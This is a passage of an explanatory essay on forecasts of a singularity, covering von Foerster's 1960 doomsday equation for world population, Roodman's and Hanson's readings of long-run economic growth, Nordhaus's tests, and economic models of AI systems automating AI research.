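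The press quickly took up the date. Science News' *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960) appeared fifteen days after the paper, and the comic strip *Pogo* ran a series about it. According to bdnews24's *1960 Science paper predicted human population doomsday on Nov 13, 2026* (2026), mathematicians and demographers attacked the work in the letters pages of *Science*, while the authors defended their calculations. The historian Alan MacEachern, who has read von Foerster's archived papers, describes in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (2026) how von Foerster wrote a withering reply to one letter, learned that its writer had been joking, and hurried to revise the reply before it went to press.

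### How well the date stayed in place

Von Foerster and colleagues claimed that Charlemagne, given the equation and the population figures up to his own time, could have calculated the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. In 1960 they put their own error at about 10 years. Each of these errors is between a seventh and a quarter of the time that was left, so the error shrinks in years as the date approaches, but much less as a share of the time remaining.

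Estimates of a fixed date should agree in this way, whenever they are made. If growth had been exponential, the same equation would have produced dates about a thousand years apart for Charlemagne and Napoleon.

The claim depends on hindsight, because Charlemagne had neither the equation nor the figures. Modern scholars made the estimates for the year 800, and they had little to go on. But a rougher check is possible with a different set of estimates. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, lists world population from a million years BC to 1990, with the growth rate in each period. On the 1960 formula the time left is 0.99 divided by the growth rate, so each period implies a singular date of its own:

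| Period | Growth rate per year | Implied singular date |
|---|---|---|
| 1000–500 BC | 0.14% | about 40 BC |
| 1500–1600 | 0.25% | about 1950 |
| 1700–1750 | 0.33% | about 2025 |
| 1800–1850 | 0.58% | about 1995 |
| 1850–1875 | 0.40% | about 2110 |
| 1930–1940 | 1.08% | about 2025 |
| 1960–1970 | 2.02% | about 2015 |
| 1970–1980 | 1.86% | about 2030 |
| 1980–1990 | 1.81% | about 2040 |
| 2022–2026 | about 0.9% | about 2130 |

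Kremer divides the years from 1700 to 1970 into eleven periods. Ten of them imply dates between 1997 and 2033, which is unusually stable for a forecast, since the observer moves forward by 240 years from the first to the last.

The formula does much worse before 1500. A demographer in 500 BC who knew it would have expected population to become infinite within five centuries. Growth slowed instead, and the predicted date moved far into the future. Von Foerster and colleagues did not run into this problem because their data began around AD 1. Their close fit in the early centuries also depends on which estimates they used. Kremer's table has 170 million people in AD 1, while the formula gives only 95 million.

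After 1970 the implied date began to move later again. Between the 1980s and the 2020s it moved about 90 years later, while about 40 years passed. The date is getting further away because growth has become slower than exponential, whereas Kelly's mirage stays at a constant distance from the observer.

### The formula and the record

Measured by the number of people, the formula did well for decades after 1960:

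| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2016 | 16.9 | about 7.5 |
| Start of 2026 | 205 | about 8.3 |

In the 1970s and 1980s the formula was more accurate than most professional projections, which were too low. MacEachern's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (Mapping Ignorance, 2026) puts the turning point around 1993, when the real population began to fall behind the curve. Other accounts put the end of the close fit in the late 1970s.

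The growth rates show the formula failing earlier. In the 1960s the population grew by 2.0% a year, compared with 1.6% under the formula. In the 1980s it grew by 1.8%, compared with 2.4%. The real population was about 12% above the curve in 1980 but growing more slowly, so the two agreed closely around 1993 only because they were crossing. By then the growth rate had been falling for more than twenty years and was no longer proportional to the population, as the calculation of the singular date had assumed.

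The forecast is wrong even allowing for its margin of error. If t* were as late as the middle of 2032, with the other constants unchanged, the formula would give about 33 billion people in November 2026.

Population would have stopped following the curve before its singular date, whatever people had chosen to do. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that on von Foerster's mathematics the population would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. A pregnancy takes nine months, and this fixed delay rules out an infinite point, just as a factory step of fixed length does in models of machine research.

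The birth rate sets a tighter limit. *News just in* (Hart, 2026) gives the 1960 birth rate as 32 per 1,000 people a year. At that rate, the population could not grow by more than 3.2% a year even if nobody died, and the growth rate in the formula passes 3.2% in 1996. Falling death rates had driven much of the acceleration before 1960, but they could not have done so for much longer. The birth rate would have had to rise for the population to stay on the curve into the twenty-first century.

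The paper's most quoted line is that our great-great-grandchildren will not starve but be "squeezed to death". MacEachern found that in an earlier draft they would choke instead. Under the paper's formula, population would reach one person per square metre of land only about eleven hours before it became infinite.

### Why more people might mean faster growth

Von Foerster and colleagues did not explain in detail how a larger coalition raises the growth rate. Kremer, an economist, proposed that it does so through ideas. An invention costs the same to make however many people use it. If everyone has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people will produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use every invention.

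Kremer's simplest model has two parts. The first comes from the economist Thomas Malthus, who argued that population grows whenever people have more than they need to live on, until crowding on the land brings income back down. Kremer writes output as A × p^α, where A is the level of technology, p is population and α is a number below 1, because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the last. If income per person always returns to the same level, population is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). Kremer puts 1 − α, the share of output that goes to landowners, at no more than about a third. At a third, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports 3% more people.

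The second part is the supply of ideas:

growth rate of technology = g × p

where g is the research output of each person. Combining the two gives

growth rate of population = g × p/(1 − α)

The growth rate is proportional to the population, as in the 1960 paper, so growth has a singular date. Kremer also tried a less generous assumption, in which each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. The growth rate is then proportional to about p^(2/3), which still leads to a singular date.

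Kremer found that the proportionality holds over most of history, though not for the most recent decades. Data for the world as a whole are weak evidence, since population and growth could both have risen for some other reason, so he also compared societies that had no way of exchanging technology. In those that started with more people, technology and population both grew faster, as the model predicts.

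The economist Javier Birchenall (2016) challenges both findings in *Population and development redux*. He reports that the associations between population and growth in modern data are completely reversed in premodern data, and that the result for isolated societies also reverses after accounting for other relevant differences between them. Kremer's own table also shows a larger population growing more slowly. From 1000 to 200 BC, the population tripled from 50 million to 150 million. It was larger throughout the first thousand years AD, but grew at only about a third of the earlier rate, from 170 million to 265 million.

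Birchenall returned to the doomsday forecast in a *Science* article in the autumn of 2026. TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026), which links to that article, reports that the connection between population size and growth began to weaken in the mid-1960s. Adding United Nations figures up to 2023 also weakens Kremer's result. The new observations cover a tiny part of the timeline but include the largest populations, so they strongly influence any fitted line.

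The recent figures show that the feedback has stopped. Birchenall's earlier results raise the possibility that it was never as general as the smooth curve implies, and that most of the evidence for it comes from the exceptional growth between about 1700 and 1970. Either way, the predicted date of infinite population was stable during that period and then lost its basis within about a decade.

### Why growth slowed

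People began to have fewer children. According to Hart, women had an average of five children in 1960 and now have 2.2, and the birth rate has halved, from 32 to 16 per 1,000 people a year. The population took 48 years to double from 2 billion to 4 billion, and another 48 to reach 8 billion in 2022. On a hyperbolic curve, the second doubling would have taken about half as long as the first. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026), in *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, likewise attribute slower population growth to a worldwide fall in birth rates over seven decades.

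Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". Kremer did, in a more general version of his model. In the simple version, population instantly grows enough to absorb every gain in income. But if technology improves faster than population can grow, income rises, and in rich societies higher income goes with smaller families. The growth in ideas that speeds up population growth can therefore also end it. A curve fitted to the figures up to 1958 could not have shown this, because world population growth had not yet begun to slow.

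At least one person expected population growth to slow without using a mathematical curve. In November 1960 a housewife in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, read about the forecast and wrote to von Foerster. In the letter, which MacEachern quotes, she complained of the "half safe birth control methods" that doctors offered. If women could have only the children they wanted, she wrote, "our problem of over population would soon be regulated". Von Foerster replied that he agreed with everything she said.

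His paper had proposed something similar, a control mechanism called a "peoplo-stat" that would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature. At the time, this meant cutting the birth rate by about half and the average family to slightly more than two children. Both have since fallen by almost exactly that much, though there is no sign that the paper caused it. The population is still growing because death rates have also fallen and the large generations born earlier have been having children.

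Whether the forecast failed depends partly on how it was meant. *Time* magazine reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not really believe in the infinity and used it to draw attention to the need for population control. *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) makes the same case in reply to Birchenall's article in *Science*. Luis Rocha, a complex systems researcher who knew von Foerster, had discussed the original paper with him. He describes it as a tongue-in-cheek warning that also made the point that past data are a poor guide to systems that can adapt and regulate themselves.

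The paper supports the first part of this reading. Its forecast holds only if past growth continues, and it ends by asking people to prevent that. The second part rests mainly on Rocha's memory of the conversation. Elsewhere in the paper, von Foerster and his students extrapolate seriously. They conclude "with considerable confidence" that food technology will keep up with population for at least three more generations, because it had done so for a hundred. That forecast has held up fairly well so far.

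### The "cancelled" singularity

In a 2019 essay that he labels very speculative, the writer Scott Alexander argues that the end of accelerating population growth also cancelled a wider singularity. He plots how long the world economy took to double at each point in history. The doubling times shrink along a nearly straight line that points to the early twenty-first century, but they stop shrinking in about 1960.

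Alexander explains the break using Kremer's loop between people and ideas. Industrial societies broke the loop when they began to turn extra wealth into machines instead of children. A tractor does the work of many farmhands, but it "can't invent things". Economies kept growing, but their growth rate stopped rising.

Alexander overstates how steady the old trend was. He writes that an ancient Egyptian economist with modern methods would also have predicted infinity for the early twenty-first century. But he also holds that income per person hardly changed in ancient times. If so, the economy must have grown at about the same rate as the population, and Kremer's figures for 1000 to 500 BC imply a date of about 40 BC. Alexander's explanation for the break still requires only that the faster growth of the last few centuries depended on growing numbers of people.

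If slower population growth ended the acceleration, another source of researchers could restart it. Alexander suggests that AI might be one, even if it is not much smarter than people, because money could then buy more researchers directly. He expects that something else would eventually get in the way. The restored loop would also have its own date for infinite growth. The date calculated in 1960 depended on how quickly people had ideas and raised children, while the new one would depend on how much research a given sum of money could buy and how much money that research brought in, neither of which can be estimated from two thousand years of population figures.

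## Does the history of the world economy point to a singular date?

World output kept growing quickly after population growth slowed. Economists measure output as gross world product (GWP), the value of all the goods and services produced in a year. GWP may be a better guide to the pace of technology than population is, because richer societies can pay for more research.

David Roodman, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, reads the long record of gross world product (GWP) as a single process whose growth rate rises with its size, which leads to a singular date. The economist Robin Hanson reads the same record instead as a few long periods of steady growth, each more than a hundred times faster than the last. On Hanson's reading, the pace of growth has real thresholds, but nothing becomes infinite.

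### A growth rate that rises with output

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, puts GWP at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE and $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. The first figure is 4 million people multiplied by $400 a year, which is roughly what a person needs to survive. Roodman's technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), starts from the rule that von Foerster and colleagues applied to population:

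growth rate = s × Y^B

Y is GWP, s is a constant, and B sets how strongly the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. As in the population equation, any value of B above 0 gives a singular date. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, so the growth rate rises by about 46% each time output doubles.

A smooth curve leaves out plagues, wars and lucky inventions, so Roodman adds losses and chance:

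dY = (s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) dt + σ × √(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

This gives the change in output, dY, over a very short time, dt. The term with s is the growth from reinvesting output. The term with δ, which is negative, covers losses such as worn-out tools and forgotten skills. The last term is a random shock, in which dW is a small step equally likely to go up or down and σ sets the typical size of the steps. Roodman chose the square root mainly because it makes the equation solvable. The shocks have lasting effects. For example, a plague that shrinks the economy also lowers its growth rate afterwards.

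Roodman then simulated many alternative histories. In a set of twenty that start in 10,000 BCE, one reaches infinity by 3000 BCE, while others have not by 5000 CE. The median date from that starting point is 1527. Starting from actual output in 2019, the median is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The calculated chance of never reaching infinity is about 1 in 10⁶⁹, but this assumes the equation is correct and will stay correct.

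Roodman tested the equation by fitting it to the data before each date and comparing the next figure with the range of simulated outcomes. If the equation were right, the results would be scattered evenly across that range, with no runs of high or low values. But output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, output in 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th, and all four figures since 1990 were low in the range. Growth during the industrial revolution was therefore faster than the equation predicted from earlier data, and growth since 1990 has been slower than it predicted.

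### Infinity as a sign of instability

Roodman does not expect infinite output, because inventions take time to spread and the solar energy that reaches the Earth limits what people can produce. He interprets the infinity as a sign that an economy that invests in its own growth is unstable.

He illustrates this with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, investment raises every input to two units. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. If people keep investing the same share of output, each input now gains four units instead of one and reaches six. The inputs have tripled, so output rises ninefold, to 36, compared with a fourfold rise in the first generation.

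The standard model of growth, which Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, avoids this result by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate however rich the economy becomes. This assumption keeps overall growth steady. Roodman shows that if every input depends on output, steady growth almost never occurs. Instead, the inputs either grow toward infinity or dwindle.

The feedback that drives output towards infinity can also lead to collapse if the model includes one more limit. In one simulation, Roodman added natural resources that renew slowly and that production uses up. Output took off, resources plunged, and output fell to almost nothing. He hopes this is unrealistic, partly because people would change their behaviour as resources ran short.

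Johansen and Sornette also treat a singularity as a warning of "an important transition or change of regime". They date the singularity to 2052, give or take ten years, for both population and output. Population growth peaked around 1970, and they suggest that the transition has already begun.

### Steady rates with jumps between them

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he revised in 2000, fits two million years of world output with three exponentials:

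| Mode of growth | Doubling time | Growth per year | When it overtook the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 0.0003% | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 0.08% | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 12% | 2020 |

Hanson suggests that a faster growth mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. Reaching that threshold would then cause the change to a faster growth rate. Such a change differs from a point on a single exponential curve because growth is faster afterwards, whichever year the observer lives in.

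How sharp the threshold is depends on how the old and new modes combine. If x is the output of the old mode and y that of the new one, Hanson takes total output to be

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, the two outputs add up. When a is very large, the total is close to whichever output is larger, so growth switches almost at once. When a is close to 0, each mode helps the other and the change is gradual. Hanson estimates a at 2.4 for the change to farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and at 0.094 for the change to industry.

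On Hanson's formula, growth takes about 430 years, from roughly 1800 to 2230, to go from a tenth to nine-tenths of the way between the farming rate and the industrial rate. Someone living in the middle of that period would therefore have trouble saying when the industrial threshold occurs.

Hanson's curve misses the data by 1.7% on average, while the best-fitting hyperbola misses by 10% and reaches infinity in 2004. The comparison is not quite fair, because Hanson's model has eight adjustable parameters and a hyperbola has two or three.

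Hanson assumes that the next mode will be faster than industry by about as much as earlier modes were faster than their predecessors. This gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The date is much less certain. Estimates based on how much the economy grew under hunting and farming imply that the next mode should already have begun, in 1976 or 1996. Other methods, some of which count the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode, give dates between 2067 and 2120.

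Hanson also checked what his models would have predicted from data up to 1900. The three-mode model gave almost the same industrial doubling time, 6.4 years, but it put the change to industry in 2060 instead of 2020. He concludes that such models estimate growth rates more reliably than dates.

In a reply to a critic of both approaches, Roodman argues that Hanson's reasoning also leads to a singularity if it continues. If each growth mode lasts nine doublings and is 150 times faster than the last, and the next mode doubles output every two weeks, that mode would last 18 weeks. The following two would last about 20 hours and about eight minutes, and infinitely many modes would fit into less than five months. Hanson avoids this conclusion only by doubting that the series is endless. He expects a new mode to reach physical limits within a few decades at most.

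### How far the date moves

A singular date should stay in roughly the same place when researchers add new data or make different reasonable choices. The estimates for the world economy do not:

| Estimate | Data | Singular date |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's best hyperbola | Output to 2000 | 2004 |
| Roodman, using Brad De Long's estimates of past output | Output to 2000 | 2022 |
| Roodman | Output to 2000 | 2031 |
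| Roodman, preferred version | Output to 2019 | 2047 |
| Roodman, starting a million years ago | Output to 2019 | 2041 or 2060 |
| Johansen and Sornette | Output and population to 1998 | 2042–2062 |
| Roodman | Population to 2019 | 2175 |

The two dates in the fifth row differ only because Roodman included different numbers of recent figures. He got 2041 with one figure per decade after 1950, and 2060 with one per year.

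With data up to 2000, Roodman's median date for the singularity was 2031, or 31 years away. With data up to 2019, it was 2047, or 28 years away. The date moved 16 years later while 19 years passed, which is close to the behaviour of Kelly's mirage.

The date moved because growth did not speed up. Roodman's straight-line version of the curve to 2047 passes near the actual output of 2019, but it implies that output should by then have been growing by more than 6% a year. Actual output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of about 3.7% a year. With B at 0.55, that rate implies a singular date 50 years away, around 2069. Roodman's equation gives an earlier date because it uses only the size of the economy, not its recent growth rate.

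Hanson's model also overestimates growth in the early twenty-first century, even though the two men disagree about the shape of history. It puts the world halfway between the farming and industrial rates in 2020, which means growth of between 5% and 6% a year.

Johansen and Sornette's date is less precise than its ten-year margin suggests. Their curve fitted output well with the date set at 2040, 2050 or 2060. When they fitted a simple curve without fixing the date, they got 2078 for population and about 2067 for two indexes of US share prices. They got 2052 by adding waves that shorten as the date approaches, which also gave the curve more adjustable parameters. The shared date for population and output is also less impressive than it seems, because their output series came from De Long, who had estimated output in earlier centuries largely from population.

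### What the ancient figures can support

Much of the case for acceleration depends on estimates for times when nobody measured output. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, checked the sources and found "very little empirical support" for a hyperbolic trend before the industrial revolution. Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC, for example, seem to come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel agrees that growth sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but he thinks a single jump explains this at least as well as a trend that had been building since farming began.

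Roodman's output series has the same weakness. For most dates before 1500, he multiplied population estimates by an assumed income per person, which he took to rise with population. The history of world output before about 1800 is therefore mostly a history of population.

Roodman tested whether errors in the old figures would change his result. Cutting output in 10,000 BCE by almost two-thirds, with smaller cuts to later figures, moved the singular date only from 2047 to 2050. Raising the figures to a similar degree moved it to 2043. The date depends mainly on recent output, so uncertainty about the Stone Age hardly affects it. But each version of the test shifts all the altered figures in the same direction, so it does not resolve Garfinkel's doubt about whether the true path was a smooth curve or a series of steps.

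The AI researcher Paul Christiano defended continuous acceleration in a comment on Garfinkel's essay. He accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too poor to use. The population estimate for AD 1 could easily be wrong by a factor of two, which is enough to erase the apparent acceleration after that date. But he argued that discarding these figures makes everyone less certain without favouring the view that growth jumped from one steady rate to another. The data after 1500 are good, and in them the growth rate rose over several centuries instead of jumping. A model with three separate exponentials also has more parameters to adjust, so it should fit better even if it is wrong.

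Garfinkel prefers a messier alternative than Hanson's. He thinks growth before the industrial revolution may have followed no simple pattern, with a rough limit on how fast it could go.

In his reply, Roodman points out that Garfinkel's essay mainly tests whether B equals 1, the value Kremer found for population. A singular date needs only a B above 0. Roodman also grants that acceleration may come in episodes, all of which may be in the past. *A note on historical economic growth*, a Cold Takes blog post about the dispute, calls the old data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth.

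The argument about ancient times matters less for the singular date than it may seem. If Garfinkel is right, the world has seen perhaps one great acceleration, which is a poor basis for predicting another. Even if Roodman is right about the past, anyone who extends the trend to a singular date still has to explain why growth has not risen for half a century.

### Is growth speeding up now?

Output per person in the richest countries has long grown at a steady rate. Roodman reports that US output per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. It has multiplied almost thirtyfold in two centuries, with no sustained rise in the growth rate. Countries such as Japan and China have grown much faster for a while, but largely by adopting methods that richer countries already used, and that source of growth runs out as they catch up.

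Roodman still finds steady growth harder to explain than acceleration. A common explanation is that steady population growth supplies a steadily growing number of researchers. But US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while output per person kept growing at about the same pace. Because he sees no good theory of why growth should be constant, he thinks the past two centuries could be a pause in a longer acceleration or the start of a slowdown.

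World economic growth has slowed since the 1960s. A comment under the online essay *Hyperbolic growth* puts it at about 6% in 1965 and about 3.5% three doublings of output later. With Roodman's B of 0.55, those doublings should have raised it to about 19%. Japan's rapid catch-up raised growth in the 1960s, and slower population growth explains about one percentage point of the fall since then, but these two effects are too small to account for the gap between 3.5% and 19%.

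*Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) fits a curve to World Bank figures and finds that growth in world output is settling towards about 2.5% a year. The rate was 2.7% in 2014. These rates are lower than Roodman's, partly because his measure gives more weight to fast-growing poorer countries. If growth stays at 2.5%, anyone who applies Roodman's B will always find the singular date 73 years away.

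World output is a late indicator, however, because a new technology can grow very fast for years while it is still too small to affect the total. Christiano gives the example of an automated sector that doubles every year or two. By the time it makes up a tenth of the economy, it adds about five percentage points to growth, and a year or two later it adds ten.

William Nordhaus, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, therefore looked for earlier signs in US data in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015). He defines the singularity as the time when growth passes 20% a year, a rate at which output doubles in less than four years. He argues that cheap computing leads to a singularity only if it can easily replace other things, either in what people buy or in how firms produce. If it can't, whatever computers cannot supply, such as food, energy or human labour, eventually limits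 the economy's growth.

The outcome depends mainly on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms switch from one input to another when their relative prices change. If it is below 1, the share of spending that goes to computing shrinks as computing gets cheaper, and growth slows. If it is above 1, the share rises towards 100% and growth accelerates. Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25, in which information capital (computers, software and similar assets) improves by 10% a year. Growth exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years.

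He derived seven signs that such a process was under way:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts to goods whose prices fall fastest | It shifted slightly away from them | No |
| Productivity grows faster | Growth averaged 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, with a slight decline | No |
| Owners of capital receive a rising share of income | The share rose by about half a percentage point a year after 2000 | Yes |
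| Prices of capital goods fall ever faster relative to wages | The fall slowed from 1.5% a year in the 1990s to 0.5% after 2000 | No |
| Capital grows much faster than output | It grew slightly more slowly | No |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Software, research and other intellectual property rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Yes |
| Wages grow faster | Growth fell from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% after 2000 | No |

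Five of the seven tests were negative. Nordhaus extended the trends from the two positive tests and found that the economy would not reach the singularity for roughly a hundred years or more. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post about the version he published in 2021, reports a similar conclusion, that the singularity would not come before 2100.

The count of five to two makes the case against a singularity look a little stronger than it is. Statistics on productivity and real wages can miss improvements in quality, such as better phones or free online services. Nordhaus estimates that these omissions are small, but he also notes that the two tests based on shares, which are the two that came out positive, are largely immune to the problem and may be the most useful. Those positive results have other possible explanations, though. Much of the rise in capital's share may come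 from housing or measurement errors, and computers and related equipment fell as a share of all capital between 1990 and 2012.

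## Could AI that improves AI reach an infinite rate of progress?

The loop between people and ideas weakened when families became smaller. AI could replace it with a faster loop, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Economists have written equations for this loop, and in some of them the rate of progress becomes infinite at a finite date.

### The economists' model

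Most recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, dA/dt is its gain per unit of time, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that reflects each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 in Jones's model because people who do research at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.5, for example, four times as many researchers only double the speed of progress. The exponent β is above 0, so new ideas become harder to find as technology advances.

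Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ × L^λ × A^(−β). With a fixed number of researchers, this rate falls as technology improves, so growth is slower than exponential. In Jones's account, technology kept growing exponentially only because the population did too.

The result changes if the researchers are software. Let A now be the efficiency of AI, meaning the amount of research work it does per unit of computing power, and let C be the computing power available for research. The supply of labour is then L = C × A, and the equation becomes

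dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If C is fixed, this is the familiar equation dA/dt = k × A^r, with r equal to 1 + λ − β. Growth has a singular date if r is above 1, that is, if λ is greater than β. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also uses up the easier ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. The growth rate rises if the first effect is larger.

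Ord notes that this models a "labour explosion", because A measures how cheaply AI works, not how intelligent it is. He treats the model as a lower bound, since the AIs doing the research could also make their successors more intelligent.

### How large are λ and β?

The ratio λ/β decides whether the equation has a singular date, and researchers can estimate it from past growth. If technology and the research effort behind it have both grown at steady rates, the two effects must have balanced, so

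λ/β = growth rate of technology / growth rate of research effort

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that AI efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and the staff of leading AI companies about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the two logarithmic growth rates is 1.07, just above the threshold of 1.

Other researchers have made similar estimates for several kinds of software. Ege Erdil and colleagues studied chess programs, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden studied computer vision, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill studied both computer vision and language models. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson concluded that AI software probably improves faster than the research effort needed to improve it. Tadepalli compares the results:

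| Estimate | Software | Central value of λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none given | 1–4 |

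Most of the central values are above 1, but only one range lies entirely above it. The estimates may also be too high, because AI companies have added chips as well as staff, and some of the progress came from running more experiments. Dividing all of the progress by the growth in staff credits the staff with what the chips contributed.

Even an exact value of λ/β would not fix the date, because the date depends on the difference between λ and β. For illustration, Li and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from earlier work by Alan Chan and colleagues, with efficiency doubling every 4.5 months at first. The smooth equation then reaches infinity in about 17 months. But this λ is above the maximum of 1 in Jones's model. If the ratio stays the same, the date is about 23 months away when λ is 1 and nearly four years away when λ is 0.5. Chan and colleagues interpret the infinity as the point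 where the model breaks down, not as a forecast.

### Tasks that AI can't do

The basic model assumes that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli's alternative builds on a model that the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied to automation in 2017. Research consists of many tasks, and AI can do only some of them. The tasks are complements, so a large amount of one can't fully make up for a shortage of another. Efficiency is the amount of work AI does per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do, and capability is the share of tasks it can do.

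If AI can do a share α of the tasks, even unlimited computing power can multiply research output by no more than

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

compared with human researchers alone. Here σ measures how easily one task substitutes for another. It is 0 if no substitution is possible, and Tadepalli's main estimate is 0.61.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Maximum gain if σ = 0 | Maximum gain if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
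| 50% | 2-fold | about 6-fold |
| 90% | 10-fold | about 370-fold |
| 99% | 100-fold | about 130,000-fold |

These limits are finite, but they rise as AI learns to do more. Growth can therefore reach a singularity at a finite date even if AI never does every task, as long as the share left to people shrinks fast enough. Efficiency must also meet a separate condition, which in the simple model is λ/β above 1. If AI learned new tasks without becoming more efficient, it would only spread the same computing power over more work.

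Tadepalli used METR's time horizon, the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, to estimate how fast the human share is shrinking. Each doubling of the horizon would automate about 60% of the remaining work, given how long research tasks take people. Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the range of published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of them. In another 37%, capability grew fast enough but efficiency did not.

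Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. It mostly reflects how little anyone knows about efficiency. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth led to an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the loop of AI improving AI is already strong enough to accelerate without extra people or chips. It measures ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. The paper estimates that raising a model's score by one point takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency. The loop can sustain itself only if that extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive, and reports from engineers suggest a gain of only about 9%.

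On these figures, each improvement leads to another only 0.6 times as large. Such a loop does not accelerate on its own, but it amplifies progress from other sources. The series 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … adds up to 2.5, so the loop would eventually make progress 2.5 times as fast as those sources alone would. Cunningham and colleagues describe the calculation as very rough and think the 9% is rising.

Cunningham and colleagues' result doesn't contradict Tadepalli's, because they estimate how strong the loop is now, while Tadepalli's conditions describe what would eventually happen if AI kept taking over research tasks at the recent pace.

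### Too many researchers for the laboratory

AI researchers need computing power to run experiments as well as to think. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines what happens if experiments and researchers are complements, meaning that more of one can't make up for a lack of the other. A fixed number of chips then limits useful research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Growth at fixed computing power could still be singular, but only if each discovery made the next one easier to find. In that case, human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI, which the paper considers fairly implausible. If researchers can readily substitute for experiments, the explosion remains possible. According to Cunningham and colleagues, attempts to measure how readily they can do so have been inconclusive.

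Steps that have to wait for others may also limit how fast research can go. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers, with today's tools, could do this in ten minutes. In Jones's equation, by contrast, the exponent λ reduces what each extra researcher adds, but enough researchers can still make progress as fast as you like at any moment.

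Trammell adds a limit that rises as people and machines find better ways to divide research and combine the results. There are three cases:

- If the limit rises at least as fast as the supply of researchers, the usual condition on λ and β still applies.
- If it rises more slowly than that, but still faster than technology in general, an explosion happens later.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

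Nobody has measured which case applies to AI. Trammell expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people, because they can start with the same knowledge and share all their records. This could greatly raise the limit on how many can work together, but the limit would still be finite.

AI research can't avoid the waiting by trying every possible model at once, because there are too many. Trammell considers models with ten trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Even if each parameter could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models. Storing them with today's technology would take a cube so large that light would need more than 10^(1 trillion) years to cross it. Researchers therefore have to choose which experiments to run, and they have to learn from earlier results to choose well.

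### More than one loop

All the conditions so far assume a fixed amount of computing power. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes two loops besides software. AI can design better chips, and AI and robots can build more of them. Better AI also earns money that pays for more chips and research, which creates a financial loop.

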